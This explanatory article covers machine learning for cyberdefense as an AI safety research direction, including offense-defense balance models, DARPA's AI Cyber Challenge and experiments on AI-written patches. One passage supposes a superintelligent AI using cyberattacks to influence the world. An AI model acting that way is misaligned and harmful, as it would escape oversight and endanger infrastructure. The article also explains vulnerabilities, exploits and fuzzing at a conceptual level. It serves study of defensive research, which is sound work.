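# Machine learning for cyberdefense as an AI safety research direction

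## The 2022 proposal and what it counted as defense

Machine learning for cyberdefense uses software that learns patterns from data to protect computers and networks from attack. Security companies have long sold such tools, mostly to catch malicious programs and intruders. In 2022 two AI safety researchers, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside, proposed the field as a way to lower the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI. They classified it as "systemic safety", which deals with hazards in the setting where people use AI, such as insecure software, rather than in the AI model itself.

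Cyberdefense bears fairly directly on AI safety because an AI model is a set of files on computers, and someone who breaks into those computers may be able to copy the files or take over the system that runs them. The proposal is contestable because attackers can use machine learning too, and some of the tools that help defenders find flaws will also help attackers find them. It is therefore unclear whether better AI for finding and fixing software flaws leaves the world safer on balance.

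### Security terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make the software do what its owner does not allow. Suppose an image viewer sets aside 1,000 bytes of memory for a caption and never checks how long the caption is. A longer caption overwrites the neighboring memory, and a carefully written one can make the viewer run instructions of the sender's choosing. An image with such a caption is an exploit, which is an input or program that makes use of a vulnerability. The flaw is a zero-day as long as it is unknown to the software's maintainers, who are the people responsible for the project and, in open source, often unpaid volunteers.

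Defenders look for the same flaws. One established method is fuzzing, which means running a program on many varied inputs and watching for crashes. An input that triggers a flaw is called a proof of vulnerability, or PoV. It shows the maintainers that the flaw is real, but it also gives attackers a head start on an exploit. So researchers usually practice coordinated disclosure, which means they report the flaw privately and publish it only after the maintainers have had time to fix it. A published flaw commonly receives a CVE, a numbered entry in the public catalog of known vulnerabilities.

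The fix is a patch, a change to the code meant to remove the vulnerability. It protects only the users who install it, and it may not work. A patch that makes the viewer reject every caption stops the crash but breaks the program for honest users. Another might check the caption's length in one place and miss a second path to the same memory. A patch with either fault is semantically incorrect if it passes the automatic tests.

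Some organizations also pay for penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points. An automated penetration tester, or "pentester", is software that does this job. A cyber reasoning system does more of the defensive work, finding, proving and patching vulnerabilities without human help. The offense-defense balance is how much a technology helps attackers compared with defenders.

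### From a research roadmap to a safety proposal

The idea predates the 2022 posts. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) divided safety research into robustness (withstanding hazards), monitoring (spotting them), alignment (steering what AI systems pursue) and systemic safety. Its two examples of systemic safety were cybersecurity and better decision-making by political leaders. The paper was written for an academic audience and kept to fairly near-term worries. It warned that malicious actors could seize control of an AI system through the ordinary software around it, and that if someone could fine-tune a language model for hacking, hacking might require far less skill.

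The proposal rested on an economic view of security, in which defenders rarely make an attack impossible but try to make it not worth the trouble. In a simple model, an attacker who would gain *V* from a success, and who succeeds with probability *p*, has reason to attack when *pV* exceeds the cost *C*. Patching a flaw raises *C*, and catching intruders early lowers *p*. If AI pushes *C* toward zero, attacks that are unlikely to succeed or that hit minor targets become worthwhile too. Hendrycks and colleagues feared that attackers would then have many options that take almost no effort. They called the severity of the risk speculative, but noted that little research at the time applied deep learning to security.

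Hendrycks and Woodside returned to the subject in a series of posts titled Pragmatic AI Safety, this time openly discussing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent damage to humanity's prospects. They set out general criteria for any safety research in the fourth post and included the proposal, "ML for Cyberdefense", in the fifth.

One test is tractability, which means that researchers should work on problems they can measure and improve step by step, without waiting for a method that makes AI completely safe. Raising an adversary's costs therefore counts as progress even when some attacks still succeed. Another test concerns capabilities externalities, which occur when safety research also makes AI systems more capable in general. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) gives the example of a researcher who tries to raise a model's score on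 a safety measure. Making the whole model smarter can raise the score, but a smarter model can also do more harm, so it is unclear whether overall safety improved. Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to measure both safety and general capabilities, and to prefer methods that raise only the safety score.

The fourth post also contains the idea most relevant to security, which is that safety depends on how defensive capability compares with offensive capability and on which is growing faster. Hendrycks and Woodside use this idea to object to the argument that future systems will be so capable that work on defense today is pointless. Both capabilities may become very high, but they saw no decisive reason to expect offense to become far stronger than defense. They were writing about AI systems that restrain other AI systems, but the point also applies to software, where a tool that doubles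 both capabilities leaves their ratio unchanged. In the post's closing summary, they similarly call for safety to improve faster relative to capabilities.

### Three routes from computer security to AI risk

Hendrycks and Mazeika give three main reasons why computer security matters for AI risk. The simplest is theft. A developer may keep a powerful model private because it would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Thieves who copy the model's weights, which are its learned numbers, can run it without the developer's monitoring and share more copies. Hendrycks and Woodside suggest that the spread of such models might be worse than the spread of nuclear weapons. They do not argue for this comparison in the entry, but Hendrycks and Mazeika give part of an argument for it. They point out that a thief who steals a warhead has only one, while copying a model could be as easy as copy and paste.

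Hijacking is a separate danger. Even if researchers succeed in making a model pursue the goals its developers intend, a hacker who controls the software around it may still be able to change its instructions or goals.

The remaining route runs through war and has many more steps. Large automated cyberattacks could disable power grids and other national infrastructure, which could inflame relations between great powers. Governments in or near a major war tend to develop weapons they would otherwise avoid, including AI weapons. Better defenses make cyberattacks less rewarding, and so make the first step less likely. Each step is plausible, but Hendrycks and Mazeika do not estimate how likely any of them is. As evidence for attacks on power grids, they cite a study of the 2007 attacks on Estonia, which overwhelmed government, bank and news websites but did not cut the power. A better example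 is Ukraine, where hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in December 2015.

Hendrycks and Woodside also argue that cyberattacks would be among the fastest and most potent ways for a superintelligent AI to influence the world, if it wanted to. If so, hardening ordinary computers would limit what a hostile AI could do, whoever built it.

The routes require defenders to protect different organizations. To prevent theft and hijacking, they mainly need to secure the fairly small group of developers and operators of powerful models, but to make cyberwar less attractive, they need to secure utilities, hospitals, banks and governments. The tasks overlap because AI developers run much of the same open-source software as everyone else, so fixing a widely used library helps on every route. Such a fix does little to stop an employee from stealing the weights or someone from giving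 away a password over the phone.

### Ratings and objections

Hendrycks and Woodside scored each research problem from one to three on importance, neglectedness and tractability. Importance is how much risk substantial progress would remove, neglectedness is how little attention a problem receives, and tractability is how much progress extra resources would produce. Cyberdefense scored two for importance and three for both neglectedness and tractability. In the matching table by Hendrycks and Mazeika, it is the only one of twelve problems to score three for tractability, though most of the others score higher on importance. They call the values rough estimates and expect them to change.

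Tractability scored high because cyberdefense was judged to be an application of existing machine learning that may need no new fundamental research. Importance lost a point because reckless actors might build dangerous systems themselves even if they could not steal them. The neglectedness score is the hardest to defend. The only reason the entry gives is that security researchers lacked computing power, which is not the same as a lack of interest. Hendrycks and Mazeika also say that a problem is more likely to be neglected when it runs against short-term corporate incentives, but companies have a clear incentive to buy protection from hackers. The score made more sense for deep learning in security in 2021 than for security as a whole. It is also dated, since DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, opened its AI Cyber Challenge for automated bug-finding and repair in 2023.

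Hendrycks and Woodside list four criticisms of the area, without endorsing or answering them. The most serious is that general security matters little here. Particular AI models may need protection, but a world war would probably not end humanity, so safer power grids do little to reduce existential risk. The best reply is that the argument about war rests on what governments would build under the pressure of war, not on the war itself killing everyone. Models also run on general-purpose software, so it is hard to protect them without securing that software too. The criticism is still persuasive about priorities, because someone who cares mainly about extinction should probably fund security for AI developers before security for hospitals.

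Another critic might call the whole area realpolitik because it assumes that an AI system is much safer in the right hands, when the system may be about equally safe or unsafe whoever holds it. This objection is serious if the main danger is an AI that no one can control, but much weaker if the main danger is misuse. A model that reliably follows instructions will also follow a thief's instructions, and a thief who has the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

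Another worry is that money for defense will support attack research. Hendrycks and Woodside borrow the term "gain-of-function" from virology, where it describes experiments that give a virus new and sometimes more dangerous abilities. They record the view that the area can do good only if funders strongly discourage the equivalent in hacking. A funder can respond by paying for repairs and detection, and by requiring coordinated disclosure of any flaw found during the work. This reduces the risk but does not remove it, because a funder cannot control who later uses a published method. The mildest criticism is that funders should explore the area before making large commitments, which was sensible advice in 2022.

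### How detectors work and why rare attacks defeat them

Hendrycks and Woodside wanted research that is clearly defensive and hard to repurpose for attacks, "detectors and not automated pentesters". Detectors come in two common designs. A malware detector usually learns from a large collection of files that people have labeled harmful or harmless. It measures features of each file, such as the system functions the program calls and the byte patterns it contains, and learns which combinations are associated with harm. It can therefore catch new variants that a tool searching for exact copies of known malware would miss. An intrusion detector more often learns the normal pattern of activity on a network, including which machines exchange data, when, and how much. It then scores each new event by how far it departs from that pattern. In both designs, the operator sets the score above which the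 detector raises an alarm. Lowering this threshold catches more attacks but also causes more false alarms.

The trouble is that attacks are rare. Take 1,000,000 events of which 10 are malicious, and a detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless events. It catches about 10 attacks. It also flags 1% of the 999,990 harmless events, which is about 10,000 false alarms. In general, if *p* is the share of events that are malicious, *r* the share of attacks the detector catches and *f* the share of harmless events it flags, then the share of alarms that are real is

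*rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Here, about one alarm in a thousand is a real attack. At five minutes per alarm, an analyst needs more than 800 hours to find all 10 attacks.

Catching every attack instead of 99% would hardly change this figure, but lowering *f* would. For half the alarms to be real, the detector would have to flag only about one in 100,000 harmless events, a thousandfold improvement. The detector is still of some use, since a flagged event is about a hundred times more likely to be malicious than a random event. A second detector with the same error rates could screen the flagged events and cut the false alarms to about 100, provided the two make mistakes independently. Often they will not, because both would flag harmless but unusual events, such as a large backup that runs at an odd hour.

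Hendrycks and colleagues recognized part of this problem. They wrote that detectors need to catch most hazards with few false alarms, or operators will suffer alarm fatigue and stop paying attention. They suggested tools that sort negligible anomalies from dangerous ones, and they pointed out that attackers adapt. In much academic work on fooling AI systems, the attacker may make only tiny changes to an input, but a malware author can rewrite the program in any way that gets it past the detector. An attacker who can submit files to the detector and see its verdicts can keep trying until one passes. A detector that caught 99% of last year's attacks may therefore do much worse on new ones.

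### Where finding flaws fits

Detectors fit the description "clearly defensive", even if an attacker can test malware against a copy of one, but not everything in the entry does. Hendrycks and Woodside begin their description of existing research with automatic detection and patching of software vulnerabilities at scale. Hendrycks and colleagues had likewise proposed that machine learning could analyze code for vulnerabilities and apply security patches, and one version of their paper also mentions fuzzing, or generating unexpected inputs for programs. Hendrycks and Mazeika stay closer to the stated rule, giving intrusion detection, firewall design and malware detection as examples of advanced work and not mentioning the search for flaws.

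A penetration tester finds a weakness, writes an exploit for it and uses the exploit to get further into the system. A vulnerability finder performs the first step, and begins the second if it produces a proof of vulnerability (PoV). Security researchers have traditionally accepted this overlap because someone can fix every flaw they find. Hendrycks and colleagues doubted that this justification would continue to hold. They thought there might be "less of a duality between offensive and defensive security in the future", so they steered researchers toward clearly defensive techniques. By their reasoning, a program that only finds flaws is a doubtful case, and patching is much easier to defend. A program that does both is defensive to the extent that working repairs reach users before attackers find the same flaws.

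The judgment that cyberdefense has few capabilities externalities has a similar problem. Hendrycks and Woodside made it because they thought most work in the area is engineering and does not influence the underlying AI models. That is fair for a malware detector, which can do little except sort files. But they also expected that models would analyze code better if they reasoned better and could follow longer sequences. Hendrycks and Mazeika list reasoning and planning among the abilities that safety researchers should be wary of improving. If a team builds a better bug-finder by training a general model to reason about programs, attackers and everyone else who writes software can use that improvement too.

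## Arguments about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

A better bug-finder that reaches both attackers and defenders may not help them equally. How much each side gains depends mainly on how thoroughly it searches and how quickly repairs reach users. "Offense-defense balance" can mean several things, including how hard attacks are and how much damage they do. Most of the theory about software flaws deals with the narrower question of how often an attacker holds a flaw that defenders have not closed.

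### Why more searching can help attackers first

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when attackers and defenders both increase their efforts. It compares defense to building a wall along a border. A wall along half the border does little because attackers can go around it, so a complete wall is worth much more than twice as much. The search for software flaws follows a similar pattern. When each side finds only a few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so most of the flaws attackers find remain unfixed. Once defenders have found nearly all the flaws, attackers have few left to exploit.

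In their simplest model, a program has *N* flaws and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. An attacker who puts in *A* units against a defender who puts in *D* can expect to hold *A*(*N* − *D*)/*N* zero-days, as long as neither puts in more than *N*. With ten flaws and equal effort, the attacker expects 0.9 zero-days when each side puts in 1 unit, 2.5 at 5 units, and 0.9 again at 9. Better tools work like extra effort, so they help attackers until each side finds half the flaws, and help defenders after that.

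This model treats a flaw as harmless once the defender finds it, but in practice someone must also write a patch and users must install it. An illustrative model can include this step. Suppose the attacker finds each of *n* flaws with probability *p*. The defender independently finds each with the same probability, and fixes a share *f* of those finds in time. The chance that the attacker holds at least one open flaw is

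1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *pf*))ⁿ.

With ten flaws, it gives these results:

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Defender fixes all finds in time | Defender fixes 90% in time | Defender fixes 10% in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 61% | 65% |
| 50% | 94% | 96% | almost 100% |
| 90% | 61% | 85% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 9% | 68% | almost 100% |

With perfect repair, the attacker's chances rise and then fall as the shared tools improve, as Garfinkel and Dafoe predict. If defenders find flaws but fix only half of them or fewer in time, the fall disappears and every improvement in the tools helps the attacker. Even if they fix 90% in time, defenders are slightly worse off with near-perfect tools than with poor ones. The exact percentages mean little, because real flaws vary in difficulty and an attacker who finds one still has to exploit it. But the model shows that better search cannot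 make up for slow repair.

### Whether both sides find the same flaws

The independence assumption matters as well, and security researchers were arguing about it long before modern AI. Rescorla (*Is finding security holes a good idea?*, 2004) pointed out that a flaw known only to a well-meaning researcher causes no break-ins until attackers find it themselves or someone discloses it. If attackers were unlikely to find it, disclosure may do more harm than good, because some users will not install the patch. Rescorla also found no clear evidence that years of bug-hunting had made software noticeably better.

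Cramer (2004) objected on the Bugtraq mailing list that Rescorla had assumed a very low chance of rediscovery because software contains so many bugs and people had found so few of them. Another critic said that in his experience different people often find the same bugs. Rescorla replied that the question was open and needed more study.

In 2017, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied a private collection of about 200 zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 6% of the underlying flaws within a year. That year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris used public records, mostly for browsers and phones, to estimate that a second party independently finds 15% to 20% of flaws within a year. The estimates may differ because an exploit collection tends to contain flaws that others have missed, while many people search for flaws in popular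 browsers. On either estimate, defenders who repaired every flaw they found would close at most about a fifth of an attacker's flaws in a year. Rescorla's doubts were therefore reasonable when people did most of the searching.

AI could increase or decrease the overlap between the flaws that attackers and defenders find. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that highly optimized tools may find the same flaws more often than people do, which would favor defenders. Chauvin (2026), in *Vulnerabilities and exploits: where are we headed?*, expects a large overlap when both sides run the same AI model on the same code. Attackers can try to avoid this overlap, and Chauvin notes that they already look for code that nobody has fuzzed. Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, raise the possibility that randomness in AI output leads the two sides to different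 flaws even when defenders spend more.

Both views could be right, depending on how many times each side runs a model. After a few runs, an attacker and a defender may have found different flaws. After thousands, each should have found most of what the model can find, so their lists should converge. None of these authors measured how much the flaws found by different AI tools overlap. Even if the overlap were complete, an attacker could still use every flaw that the defender had not fixed.

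Another simplification is that the program never changes. Real programmers keep adding code, and some of it contains new flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that defenders would have a decisive advantage if they could find a large majority of flaws faster than new ones appear. Chauvin thinks this is achievable, partly because developers can search code for flaws before release, when no users are running it.

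As evidence, Chauvin offers a personal guess that Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected organizations in April 2026, together with earlier tools, probably found 70% to 80% of the severe flaws in the code it reviewed. Under the illustrative model, attackers with equally good tools who searched independently would still have an 83% to 91% chance of holding an open flaw, even if defenders fixed every flaw they found. Chauvin's optimism therefore requires that attackers and defenders find largely the same flaws, that defenders get a head start, or that search improves further.

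### Advantages on each side

The vendor of closed software has the source code, while attackers usually have only the compiled program, which is much harder to read. Guo and colleagues expect AI to get better at reverse engineering compiled programs, which may shrink this advantage. With open-source software, both sides can read the same code. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) recounts the legal scholar Peter Swire's argument that openness nonetheless helps defenders more, because software flaws are hard to keep secret and public knowledge of them prompts programmers to fix them.

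Repairs accumulate, which gives defenders a more lasting advantage. A correct patch protects every copy of the software that receives it, and the attacker has to find another vulnerability. Guo and colleagues expect this to favor defenders in the long run, especially if AI makes formal verification (proving mathematically that a program behaves as specified) less laborious. Formal verification has taken too much work for most software. The proof for seL4, the core of a small operating system, took experts tens of person-years.

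Guo and colleagues expect AI to help attackers more in the short run, mainly because mistakes do more harm to defenders. An attacker whose exploit fails can try again or choose another target, but a faulty automatic patch may shut down the system it was supposed to protect, so people have to check it first. Attackers can therefore use unreliable AI sooner than defenders can. This argument is persuasive, but it becomes weaker as AI becomes more reliable.

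One flaw may be enough to get into a network, but an intruder usually needs several more steps to reach anything valuable, and defenders can catch the intrusion at any of them. This weakens the argument that an attacker needs to succeed only once. AI is also improving at these later steps. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in three of ten attempts. The test networks had no active defenders, so the result does not show how often detection would have stopped the attack.

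Attackers can also learn from patches by comparing a program before and after an update to work out what the flaw was, then using it against anyone who has not updated. Chauvin expects AI to speed this up by writing exploits. In 2025 about 4,000 published flaws received a "critical" rating, but the US cybersecurity agency CISA added only about 240 to its list of flaws that attackers had used. Chauvin attributes most of the difference to attackers' lack of time. That probably explains part of it, but some critical flaws are in software that few valuable targets run, and some attacks go unnoticed.

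Many systems also receive patches late or never. Guo and colleagues cite an average of 471 days for hospitals to deploy a fix. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, Schneier and Raghavan (2026) distinguish systems that are easy to patch and check, such as phones, browsers and major internet services, from those that are not, such as industrial equipment and household appliances. For equipment that no one can patch, they recommend a strict and frequently updated firewall, so that an attacker cannot easily reach the flaw. They expect defense to win "eventually, probably", perhaps after a few years of constant hacks. Chauvin likewise expects a difficult 2026 and 2027. These forecasts only weakly confirm one another, because they all rest largely on the observation that AI speeds up the search for flaws before it speeds up patching.

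The outcome also depends on who is defending, so AI may make a bank safer but a small hospital easier to attack. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which deals with organizations that lag behind in security, points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result helps only companies that invest in defense. An article in Lawfare argues that AI makes the least difference when states attack large, wealthy organizations, partly because large networks produce more data for defensive AI to analyze.

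The Center for Security and Emerging Technology's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists 44 expected effects of AI and concludes that no single answer covers them all. The summary of a shorter companion brief, Andrew Lohn's *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, adds that defenders can act to improve their odds. This approach is sensible because the balance depends partly on decisions people have yet to make, such as how much to spend on repair.

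### Hendrycks's later position

Three years after the original proposal, Hendrycks took a more pessimistic view in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). It argues that AI often favors offense, mainly in biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. The infrastructure argument is based on "patch lag", the delay in installing software updates. Operators of power and water systems may be unable to interrupt service for an update, may need old software for compatibility, or may run programs whose developer has gone out of business. *Superintelligence Strategy* accepts that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, can be more resilient.

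They conclude from this that people should spread a dual-use technology widely if it favors defense, and limit access to it if it favors offense and could cause a catastrophe. They call the choice debatable if the technology favors offense but the harm would stay local. This rule is hard to apply to a model that finds software bugs, because it may favor defense in browsers and offense in water plants, and a developer who releases it cannot restrict its use to browsers.

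The 2025 position weakens part of the case for cyberdefense research. One original reason for this research was to make attacks on infrastructure less likely, but a better tool for finding bugs helps little where operators cannot install the patches. Research on isolating old equipment or replacing it safely would address that problem more directly. The 2025 position does not directly contradict the 2022 posts, which expected no decisive advantage for offense when AI systems restrain other AI systems.

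### Giving defenders stronger models first

If equal access helps attackers during the transition, developers could make access unequal for a while. Guo and colleagues recommend giving defenders early access to new models. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose "know-your-customer" checks, in which a developer verifies who users are and why they need dangerous capabilities, and withdraws access from those who misuse them. The aim is for defenders to find and fix the easier flaws before attackers have comparable tools.

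In the illustrative model, attackers and defenders both start with a 10% chance of finding each of ten flaws, and defenders then receive an AI model that raises their chance to 90%. If defenders fix every flaw they find in time, the attackers' chance of knowing of at least one unfixed flaw falls from 61% to about 10%. If defenders fix only 10% of the flaws they find in time, it falls only from 65% to 61%. If attackers then obtain an equally good AI model before the remaining flaws are fixed, their chance rises to almost 100%.

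A head start therefore mainly gives defenders time to make repairs, and it may be short. According to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) urged company leaders in June 2026 to act within months, before attackers around the world have such models. A lead in model quality may also stop mattering. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that near a performance ceiling the best model may be barely better than those behind it, so safety then depends on whether the capability itself favors offense or defense.

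Some objections concern which defenders get early access to a model. Developers can most easily vet large, well-known companies, which already have the best security teams. Small software projects and independent researchers also find many flaws, but they may have to wait. When Anthropic gave selected firms early access to Mythos Preview, its existing terms excluded companies controlled from China and Russia. Mosk compares this exclusion to an export control set by a private company, and warns that a country's software security may come to depend on access to foreign models. Excluded countries then have a reason to build their own models, which could shorten defenders' head start.

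Vetting can also fail, since an approved employee may pass on a working exploit or a thief may steal the model. These risks grow with every organization the developer admits, but admitting very few leaves more software unchecked for vulnerabilities. The best compromise is probably to admit organizations according to how much widely used software they can repair, and to pay for repairs in projects that cannot afford them. People outside the program who use the same software would still benefit from the patches, but each published patch would also put those who update slowly at greater risk.

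## Controlled tests: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge and patching experiments

Early access to a strong model helps defenders only if they can turn the flaws they find into working patches. The largest controlled test of that ability is the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, a US government health research agency. Several groups have since tested newer AI models on patching alone. The testers in these experiments usually know where the flaws are and what a good patch looks like. In real projects, repair rates also depend on maintainers and users.

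### How the Challenge worked

Each team had to build a cyber reasoning system (CRS). Seven of the 42 teams reached the final in 2025, where their systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on credits for commercial language models.

*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the final in detail. Its authors include competitors and organizers, so they had access to every finalist's code and the full results, but they also have a stake in how the competition looks. The final had 53 tasks based on real open-source programs in C or Java, such as the download tool curl and the network analyzer Wireshark. The organizers planted 63 flaws. They wrote most of them by hand, based on past flaws, so that a language model could not simply reproduce a published fix from its training data. Some tasks required searching the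 whole program, while others covered only a recent change, like the check a maintainer might make when accepting new code.

A proof of vulnerability (PoV) earned up to 2 points and a patch up to 6, because a patch solves the maintainers' problem. Both lost value over time, down to half at the deadline. Teams could earn up to 7 more points for correctly linking a PoV, its patch and a related bug report, and they lost points for a wrong link. To discourage guessing, the organizers multiplied scores by an accuracy factor. Team Atlanta, the eventual winner, gives it as 1 − (1 − *a*)⁴, where *a* is the share of submissions that are correct. A team that got half its submissions wrong therefore lost only about 6% of its score. The small penalty encouraged experiments, but real maintainers would lose much more if half the patches they received were wrong, because they would have to review them all.

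DARPA's earlier contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, ended in 2016. Its systems wrote exploits against their opponents as well as patches for themselves. They worked on compiled programs made for the contest, which ran on a stripped-down operating system. In the AI Cyber Challenge, the systems worked on the source code of real software, did not attack one another, and could use language models, which the 2016 teams did not have. This contest is closer to the clearly defensive research that Hendrycks and Woodside wanted, although it still rewarded PoVs.

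### One flaw, from search to patch

One planted flaw was in Commons Compress, a Java library that unpacks archives such as ZIP files. An archive can contain symbolic links, which are entries that point to another file or folder. An attacker could use these links to disguise a path leading outside the folder where the files belong.

A CRS first builds the program with sanitizers, which are checks that stop the program when it does something forbidden, such as reading memory it should not touch. It then fuzzes the program through a harness, a small piece of code that passes inputs to the part being tested. Plain fuzzing did not find the archive flaw, presumably because random changes rarely produce a valid archive with the right links. Most finalists therefore also used a language model to read the code, list suspicious places and write a short script that generates a suitable input. The fuzzer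 can vary the language model's failed attempts until one succeeds, and its record of which code has run helps the language model choose what to try next.

An input that sets off a sanitizer is a PoV. The CRS compares the PoV with earlier crashes to avoid reporting the same flaw twice, then submits it. Next, it looks for the root cause, which may be far from the line where the program failed. A language model writes a patch, and the CRS rebuilds the program, reruns the PoV and usually runs the project's own tests. If a check fails, the language model receives the error messages and tries again. Some teams also fuzzed the patched program for a few minutes, or asked a language model whether the patch dealt with the root cause. The CRS submits a patch that passes, often after checking whether the patch stops several PoVs.

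These checks can still miss a patch that breaks the program's intended behavior. In a later experiment, a simple AI agent patched the archive flaw by turning relative links into absolute ones, which give a file's full location on the computer. The patch passed every automatic check, but links in harmless archives would now break if someone moved the unpacked folder. A correct patch checks where each link leads without changing the link.

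### Results of the final

The seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). At the semifinal a year earlier, the competing systems found 22 flaws and patched 15 (DARPA, 2024).

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 37% | 86% |
| Planted flaws patched | 25% | 68% |
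| Found flaws patched | 68% | 80% |

The finalists patched 43 flaws, which is 80% of the 54 they found and 68% of the 63 planted, although DARPA's 2025 release describes the 68% as a share of the flaws found. The share of found flaws that teams patched rose only from 68% in the earlier round to 80% in the final, while the share of planted flaws they found more than doubled, so most of the increase in patches came from finding more flaws. The comparison is rough because the rounds used different flaws and the finalists had much larger budgets.

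The totals also combine the results of seven systems, so a project that ran only one would find and patch fewer flaws. The systems left 11 of the flaws they found unpatched. DARPA required the teams to publish their systems as open source to help defenders, but an attacker who ran them on the same code could find those flaws too.

DARPA reports that the systems cost about $152 per task and took 45 minutes to submit a patch, on average. It compares the cost with bug bounties, which pay hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars for reporting a flaw. The comparison is a little generous to the systems, because companies normally pay a bounty only for a valid report, while the $152 is an average over tasks whether or not a system found anything. The figure also presumably leaves out the engineers' time.

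The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, and the teams supplied patches for 11 of them. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in ten projects, of which the systems patched 12 (48%). This is good evidence that the systems work on more than artificial flaws, but the repair rate is well below the 80% for planted flaws.

### What separated the finalists

Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzers in parallel for up to six hours at a time to judge how hard the planted flaws were to find, using only harnesses that could reach a flaw. The fuzzers found 34 of the 63 flaws. They did much better in C (30 of 40) than in Java (4 of 23), where inputs often have to follow strict formats.

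The finalists' systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzers could not. Triggering one of them, for example, required a valid PDF file with an embedded form. Language models were probably the main reason for this success. One finalist, FuzzingBrain, found several of these flaws using only language models and parallel fuzzing. However, 15 of the 22 flaws were in tasks that helped the systems by pointing them to a recent code change.

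Reliability affected the ranking more than these abilities did. Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, scored 393 points, against 219 for the security company Trail of Bits and 211 for Theori. Both rivals were competitive early, but their systems stopped working after the third and fourth of seven phases. Another finalist's system produced more than 1,200 PoVs for a single flaw and then crashed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that applied simple methods reliably would have placed in the top three.

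Team Atlanta nearly failed as well. To avoid patching the harness instead of the program, its system skipped files with "fuzz" in their path. Hours before the deadline, the team noticed that the organizers had put "ossfuzz" in project names, so the rule might have blocked every patch. The team also ran several independently built bug-finders so that a fault in one would not stop the others. The ranking is therefore a poor guide to which method finds or repairs flaws best.

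### Patches that pass the tests but are wrong

Zhang and colleagues also gave the 63 flaws, with their PoVs, to two simple agents that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. One was Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding tool, and the other was MultiRetrieval, a small patching program. Claude Code's patches passed the automatic checks for 53 flaws, and MultiRetrieval's passed for 57. Human reviewers then judged the patches semantically incorrect for 20 of the 53 (38%) and 26 of the 57 (46%).

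Some patches suppressed a symptom without fixing its cause. For example, an agent might stop an endless loop by capping the number of repetitions without correcting the reason the loop never ended. Other patches closed one path to a flaw but left another open. A patch to an image library stopped a crash but produced wrong colors at the edges of pictures, and another patch introduced a memory leak. Using language models to write the patches cost about $340 in total, far less than the two person-weeks of human labor spent reviewing them.

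Patch accuracy varied widely among the finalists' systems. Zhang and colleagues put it at 84% for Atlantis, 79% for Trail of Bits' Buttercup, 32% for Theori's RoboDuck and 23% for FuzzingBrain. The low figures come mostly from bursts of bad submissions on one or two tasks. The more accurate systems tended to test each patch against several PoVs, fuzz the patched program or have a language model review its own work.

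### The dispute over 1Password's experiment

In 2026 the password-manager company 1Password tested newer models on harder flaws. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, describes the experiment, usually called FLAWED. The researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to repair six vulnerabilities disclosed that spring, including flaws in Linux, Chrome and the mail server Exim. They chose flaws that needed changes in several places and were too recent for the models to have seen the fixes in training. They also varied the prompts, some of which contained wrong information about the cause or the fix.

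1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports results for the 6,080 patches left after the team removed 400 attempts in which a model seemed to look up the official fix. Of these patches, 26.0% fixed the flaw and did no other harm. Another 20.1% fixed it but changed how the program behaved, for example by rejecting valid input. The remaining 53.9% left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both.

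Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* summarizes a critical reply by Trail of Bits. Trail of Bits objected that some prompts included instructions to apply the wrong fix or not to test, and that the models ran at default reasoning settings instead of the highest ones. It also found that 86% of patches (2,634 of 3,067) blocked the supplied exploit. Trail of Bits acknowledges that this figure is an upper bound on the share of correct patches, because a patch can block one exploit and leave the flaw open to others.

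Incorrect guidance explains only a small part of the poor result. The share of clean fixes rose only to 31% with correct guidance and fell to 15% with incorrect guidance. The objections about testing and reasoning settings are harder to dismiss, and 1Password now accepts that its constraints may have limited the tools.

The grading was weak too, because the two models graded their own and each other's patches. *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post by flyingpenguin, cites the original paper's acknowledgment that these grades matched human review only 65.9% of the time. By its account, the graders also missed the problem in 224 of 248 patches that repeated a known Linux bug. These misses make the models look better than they were, so even 26% is not a safe lower bound. The Linux maintainers' own first fix had the same bug, but the experiment did not systematically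 test human programmers, so it cannot show whether they would have done better.

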